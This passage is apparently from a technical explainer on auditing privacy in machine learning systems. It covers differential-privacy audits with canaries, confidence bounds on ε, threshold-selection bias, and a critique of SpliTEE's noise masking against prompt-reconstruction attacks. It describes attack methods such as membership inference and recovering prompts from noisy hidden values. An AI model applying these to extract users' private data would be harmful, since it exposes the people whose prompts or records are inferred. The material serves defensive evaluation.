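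For example, suppose a neural network that predicts a patient's sex from exposed gradients extracts 0.30 bits on new data and 0.34 bits on its training data. If training found the best fit, more data could raise the result to about 0.34 bits at most, so the evaluator could reasonably stop collecting. If the figures were 0.05 and 0.70 instead, the low score on new data would be weak evidence of safety. In both cases, a different kind of network might extract more than the training figure, because the limit applies only to the family of networks the evaluator chose.

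## How can attack results and formal bounds be combined in one evaluation?

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a system leaks, and a theorem can give an upper bound. Suppose an attacker can tell members of a training set from non-members with 60% accuracy, and the developer trained the model with differential privacy at ε = 1, which limits every attacker to 73%. The best possible attack then has an accuracy somewhere between 60% and 73%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow that range.

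*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that a differentially private algorithm's proof gives an upper bound on ε, while an audit, which attacks the algorithm, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the software probably contains a mistake. Attacks are therefore worth running even on a system with a proof.

To bracket the leakage, an attack result and a formal bound must concern the same secret, but they can assume different attackers. The attack should use only what the real attacker sees, while the proof must cover an attacker who sees at least that much. The usual proof for differentially private training assumes an attacker who sees the noisy gradients at every step, so it also covers a customer who sees only the labels from a shielded model. But a successful attack on those gradients doesn't show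 what the customer could learn, because the enclave hides the gradients from the customer.

### From error rates to ε

Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) to *e*^ε times its false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose an attack finds 5% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is 0.00001. Then ε is at least ln(0.04999/0.001), or about 3.9, so a developer's claim that ε is 2 would be wrong. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members would show only that ε is at least 0.4.

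This calculation treats the measured rates as exact, but an auditor can only estimate them from a limited number of trials. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which tests differential-privacy software, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Flip a coin to decide whether to add a canary, a record planted for the test, to the data.
2. Run the algorithm, and let the attack score how likely it is that the canary was there.
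3. Repeat many times, then guess "present" for every score above a threshold.
4. Count the errors, calculate a confidence interval for each error rate, and convert the least favourable ends of the intervals into ε.

The table shows how much the last step matters. The measured rates are 5% and 0.1% in every row, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Trials with the canary, and as many without | Correct detections | False alarms | Lower bound on ε |
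|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 3.7 |

One false alarm in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate above 0.5%, so the first row supports only about half of the original figure.

The number of trials also limits the lower bound on ε that an attack can prove, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. Even an attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind would prove only that ε is at least about 5.6. If the developer had proved that ε is at most 8, the remaining gap would be due to the number of trials, and a better attack could not close it.

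### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator tries to rebuild 300 prompts and fails every time. If the attack works on each prompt with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If an attack succeeds on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it fails on all 300 independently sampled test prompts is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. After 300 failures, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the attack succeeds on no more than about 1% of prompts like those tested. An attack that works on one prompt in 200 would still have a 22% chance of failing all 300 times, and on a service that handles a million such prompts a day, it would expose about 5,000 of them.

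The 1% limit applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, on prompts like those in the test. More trials would tighten the limit but would not show how well other attacks work. For example, a very large test of the weakest older attack on hidden states would have measured its 0.4% success rate precisely, but would not have shown that Qu and colleagues' attack could recover 88% of tokens.

A failed attack therefore leaves the lower end of the bracket near zero and doesn't move the upper end at all.

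### Audits from one training run

An audit of a training algorithm normally needs a newly trained model for every trial, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Steinke and colleagues needed only one training run because they tested many canaries at once. The auditor flips a separate coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then uses the attack to score every canary. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

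With δ = 0, an auditor can do no better than if each guess were independently correct with probability *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε). If an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 900 right, ε is at least about 2.0 with 95% confidence. The guesses aren't actually independent, because they all come from the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit still holds as long as the coin flips that decide which examples are used in training are independent.

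In a test of the method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a proved upper bound of 4 on ε, an auditor who could see the training steps showed that ε was at least 1.8. Adding the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

The true value could be between 1.8 and 4, and later work suggests that some of the gap comes from the audit. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack and raised the lower bound by up to three times. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits of some algorithms don't seem to approach the true value, however much data they use.

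*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got closer to the proved ε by keeping each canary's score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. Each score adds up many small noisy contributions during training, so the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The method fits one curve to the included canaries and another to the excluded ones, then calculates ε from how far apart the curves are. With a proved ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods.

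The improvement depends on the assumptions that the scores follow bell curves and that the other training records contribute almost nothing in the direction of the canary's gradient. The team checked the second assumption experimentally, but if either failed in another system, the calculated lower bound could be too high. The auditor must also see the noisy gradients, so if training takes place in an enclave, an outside auditor can't use this method unless the developer builds the audit into the enclave's code.

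Outsiders often cannot add canaries. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) audit a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. The two groups may differ in date or topic, a flaw that also undermines many membership tests of language models.

To correct for this, the team estimates how well a record's own features predict its membership and discounts the attack's success accordingly. The corrected bounds were still above zero for an image classifier and a small version of GPT-2. The correction works only if the two groups' features overlap, because if the features alone identify every member, the auditor can't attribute any of the attack's success to the model.

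### Choosing the threshold before seeing the scores

The confidence intervals in an audit are valid only if the auditor fixes the threshold in advance. Many published audits tried several thresholds on the same scores and reported whichever gave the highest bound. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a mechanism whose true leakage they knew. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true leakage in at most 5% of audits. When they chose the threshold that gave the highest bound afterwards, the bound exceeded the true leakage in up to 19.4% of audits, and collecting more data made the problem worse.

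They also reran several published audits with valid methods. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

| Audit | Proved ε | Lower bound, threshold chosen afterwards | Lower bound, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, many runs | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Nasr and colleagues, many runs | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |

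Some of the reduction occurs because the valid methods are overcautious, so the old figures are still reasonable estimates. But they are not safe grounds for accusing a developer of breaking a privacy guarantee, because they could lead an auditor to wrongly flag a correct implementation in up to one audit in five.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the scores and calculate the bound from the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a version that repeats this over five splits and corrects for the repetition. The auditor has to pick the method before looking at the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

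An evaluator who tries ten reconstruction attacks on an enclave using the same 300 prompts and reports the best score will tend to overstate how well that attack works. The evaluator should choose the best attack using some of the prompts and measure its success on the others.

### The attack on SpliTEE

*SpliTEE*, from September 2026, includes both a proof and an attack, so it shows how the two can fit together and where they can disagree. It adds Gaussian noise to hide the values it sends to an ordinary GPU, and the enclave later removes the noise's effect. This was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in Intel TDX. The adversary is the company that runs the service, which knows the model's weights and sees everything on the GPU. The threat model excludes side channels.

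The table gives the results of the team's decoder, a second language model trained to rebuild prompts, on its 500 test prompts.

| Exposed values | Noise setting | Token F1 | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input from the first layer | No noise | 70% | 80% |
| Three inputs from the first layer | No noise | 71% | 82% |
| One input from the first layer | ε = 1 | 16% | 5% |
| Three inputs from the first layer | ε = 1 | 15% | 5% |
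| Three inputs from the first layer | ε = 1,000 | 13% | 7% |
| Three inputs from the first layer | ε = 2,500 | 63% | 78% |
| None (comparison with an unrelated prompt) | | 21% | Not reported |

The paper's headline accuracy of almost 80% without noise is the similarity in meaning, while the overlap in tokens was about 70%. The last row is the baseline of unrelated prompts, which share more tokens than the 16% recovered with noise because they use the same common words.

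The team also asked GPT-5.4 to repair the garbled reconstructions without adding anything new. When there was no noise, the repair raised the similarity in meaning from 80% to 90%, so the raw score had understated the leak. With noise at ε = 1, it made no real difference.

### Adding up 169 calls

The bell-curve guarantee in the proof is called Gaussian differential privacy (GDP). A system is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring inputs apart is at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. In symbols, every attack must satisfy

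FNR ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of members that the attack misses, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. The highest possible balanced accuracy is Φ(μ/2).

*SpliTEE* writes this parameter as ε, but it differs from the ε in the audits above. A 1-GDP system has an ordinary ε of about 4.4 when δ is 0.00001.

When a system releases several noisy values, their parameters combine as

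μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

At a setting of 1 for each token, one call on a 100-token prompt is therefore 10-GDP, which is where the paper's guarantee stops. If the enclave separately masks all 169 calls, six in each of the model's 28 layers and one at the end, the total is

√169 × 10 = 130

At 130-GDP, the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker who can tell two prompts apart with an error rate below 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰. The ordinary ε would be about 9,000. Writing a 200-token reply would add more calls and bring the total to about 225.

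The total depends on how the enclave masks inputs that several calls share. In each layer, three of the multiplications take the same input and two others share a second one, so there are only 85 different inputs. If the enclave masked each input once and the GPU used that masked copy for every multiplication that needs it, the total would be √85 × 10, or about 92. Reusing a mask is safe here because the inputs are identical, so subtracting one masked copy from another reveals nothing. Sending the same input under three different masks is worse, since the GPU's owner can average the copies and reduce the noise by a factor of √3. *SpliTEE* ties each mask to one weight matrix and uses it only once, which suggests separate masks and a total of 130. Sharing masks would be a simple improvement, but 92-GDP, like 130-GDP, guarantees almost nothing.

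The team gives two reasons for not counting every call: the noise would be overwhelming, and the reconstruction attack already fails.

The first reason holds for the system as built. Reducing the total to 1-GDP would take 130 times as much noise as the setting of 1, and the rounding errors would grow with the noise. When the team artificially enlarged these errors to roughly that size, the replies were less than 10% similar in meaning to the originals. More precise arithmetic would avoid most of the damage, but it would use more memory and send more data to the GPU.

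For its second reason, the team treats a failed attack as an upper bound, although the decoder never combined values from different layers. It argues that a more powerful language model would probably not do much better because the noise is fresh each time. But because the values all depend on the same prompt, fresh noise lets an attacker combine them.

### Does the worst case overstate the leak?

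A better defense of *SpliTEE* is that its proof assumes the worst case. The noise is scaled to the largest change that swapping one token could cause. Real prompts may differ by much less, so the true leakage could be far below 130-GDP.

The paper's own example of this is weak because normalisation gives every vector a length of almost exactly √*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, as an earlier step in the paper proves. The paper suggests that the normalised vectors inside the model may be much shorter than the proof's limit, which is also √*d*.

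Other steps in the proof are conservative. The proof allows for two tokens whose vectors point in opposite directions, but unrelated vectors in 3,072 dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the distance between them smaller by a factor of √2. The proof also uses a loose estimate of how the model rescales these vectors, which would be too high by a factor of about 7.4, the fourth root of 3,072, if the model rescaled every dimension equally. Together, these two factors would make the real differences about a tenth as large as the proof assumes.

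On that rough estimate, the total for a 100-token prompt falls from 130 to about 12. An attacker choosing between two known, unrelated prompts would still be wrong less than once in a billion times. But for a single token, the total over all the calls would be only about 1.2, so an attacker choosing between two possible words would be right about 73% of the time. The company could probably confirm that a user had pasted in a document it already had, but it would struggle to read an unfamiliar prompt. The team's reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that the system exposes prompts word for word, but it doesn't support the claim that the GPU receives no useful information.

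The same estimate suggests that the decoder was a weak attack. The first layer's input for each token depends only on that token. At the setting of 1,000, the inputs for two different tokens would be about 95 standard deviations apart, so an attacker could compare each noisy value with all 128,256 possible tokens and nearly always find the right one. The decoder recovered nothing meaningful at that setting, but its failure doesn't show that a setting of 1 has a huge safety margin, although this lookup would also fail at 1.

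An evaluator could replace the estimate with an exact figure, because the noise is Gaussian and its size is known. They would run two prompts through the model without noise and record every value the enclave would send to the GPU. For each value, they would divide the difference between the two prompts by the standard deviation of the noise. The square root of the sum of the squared ratios is μ for that pair. This calculation needs no trained decoder or repeated trials, so it has no sampling error. The largest μ over many pairs would be a proven minimum for the system's leakage, and the gap between it and 130 would show how much of the theorem's looseness is still unexplained.

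### What a report should state

Mo and colleagues list better-grounded definitions of privacy as future work, so for now each evaluation has to state what it means by privacy. The table shows what a reader needs to know, with *SpliTEE* as the example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Whose data it is, and what counts as learning it | The user's prompt: rebuilding it, or telling which of two prompts the user sent |
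| Adversary | Who they are, what they know and what they can change | The service's operator, who knows the weights and follows the protocol |
| Observations | Everything the adversary sees, over the whole period of use | All 169 calls, for the prompt and for each token of the reply |
| Baselines | Scores with no protection, with full shielding, and for a guess without any observations | Unmasked values; the whole model in TDX; an unrelated prompt |
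| Strongest adaptive attack | How the evaluator designed it around this defence, and which observations it used | A search that tests likely words against the noisy values from every layer |
| Uncertainty | Number of independent trials, confidence level, and how the evaluator chose the attack and threshold | A confidence interval for the share of the 500 prompts recovered |
| Bound and its assumptions | The unit of protection, the number of releases it counts, and what it leaves out | 10-GDP for one call on 100 tokens; 130-GDP for 169 separately masked calls; no side channels |

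For the hospital's classifier, evaluators might report that ε is at least 1.2, with 95% confidence, based on a membership inference attack that sees only labels, and at most 4, based on the training proof. They would add that neither bound covers the scans the hospital submits for diagnosis or what the host can learn from the enclave's memory accesses.
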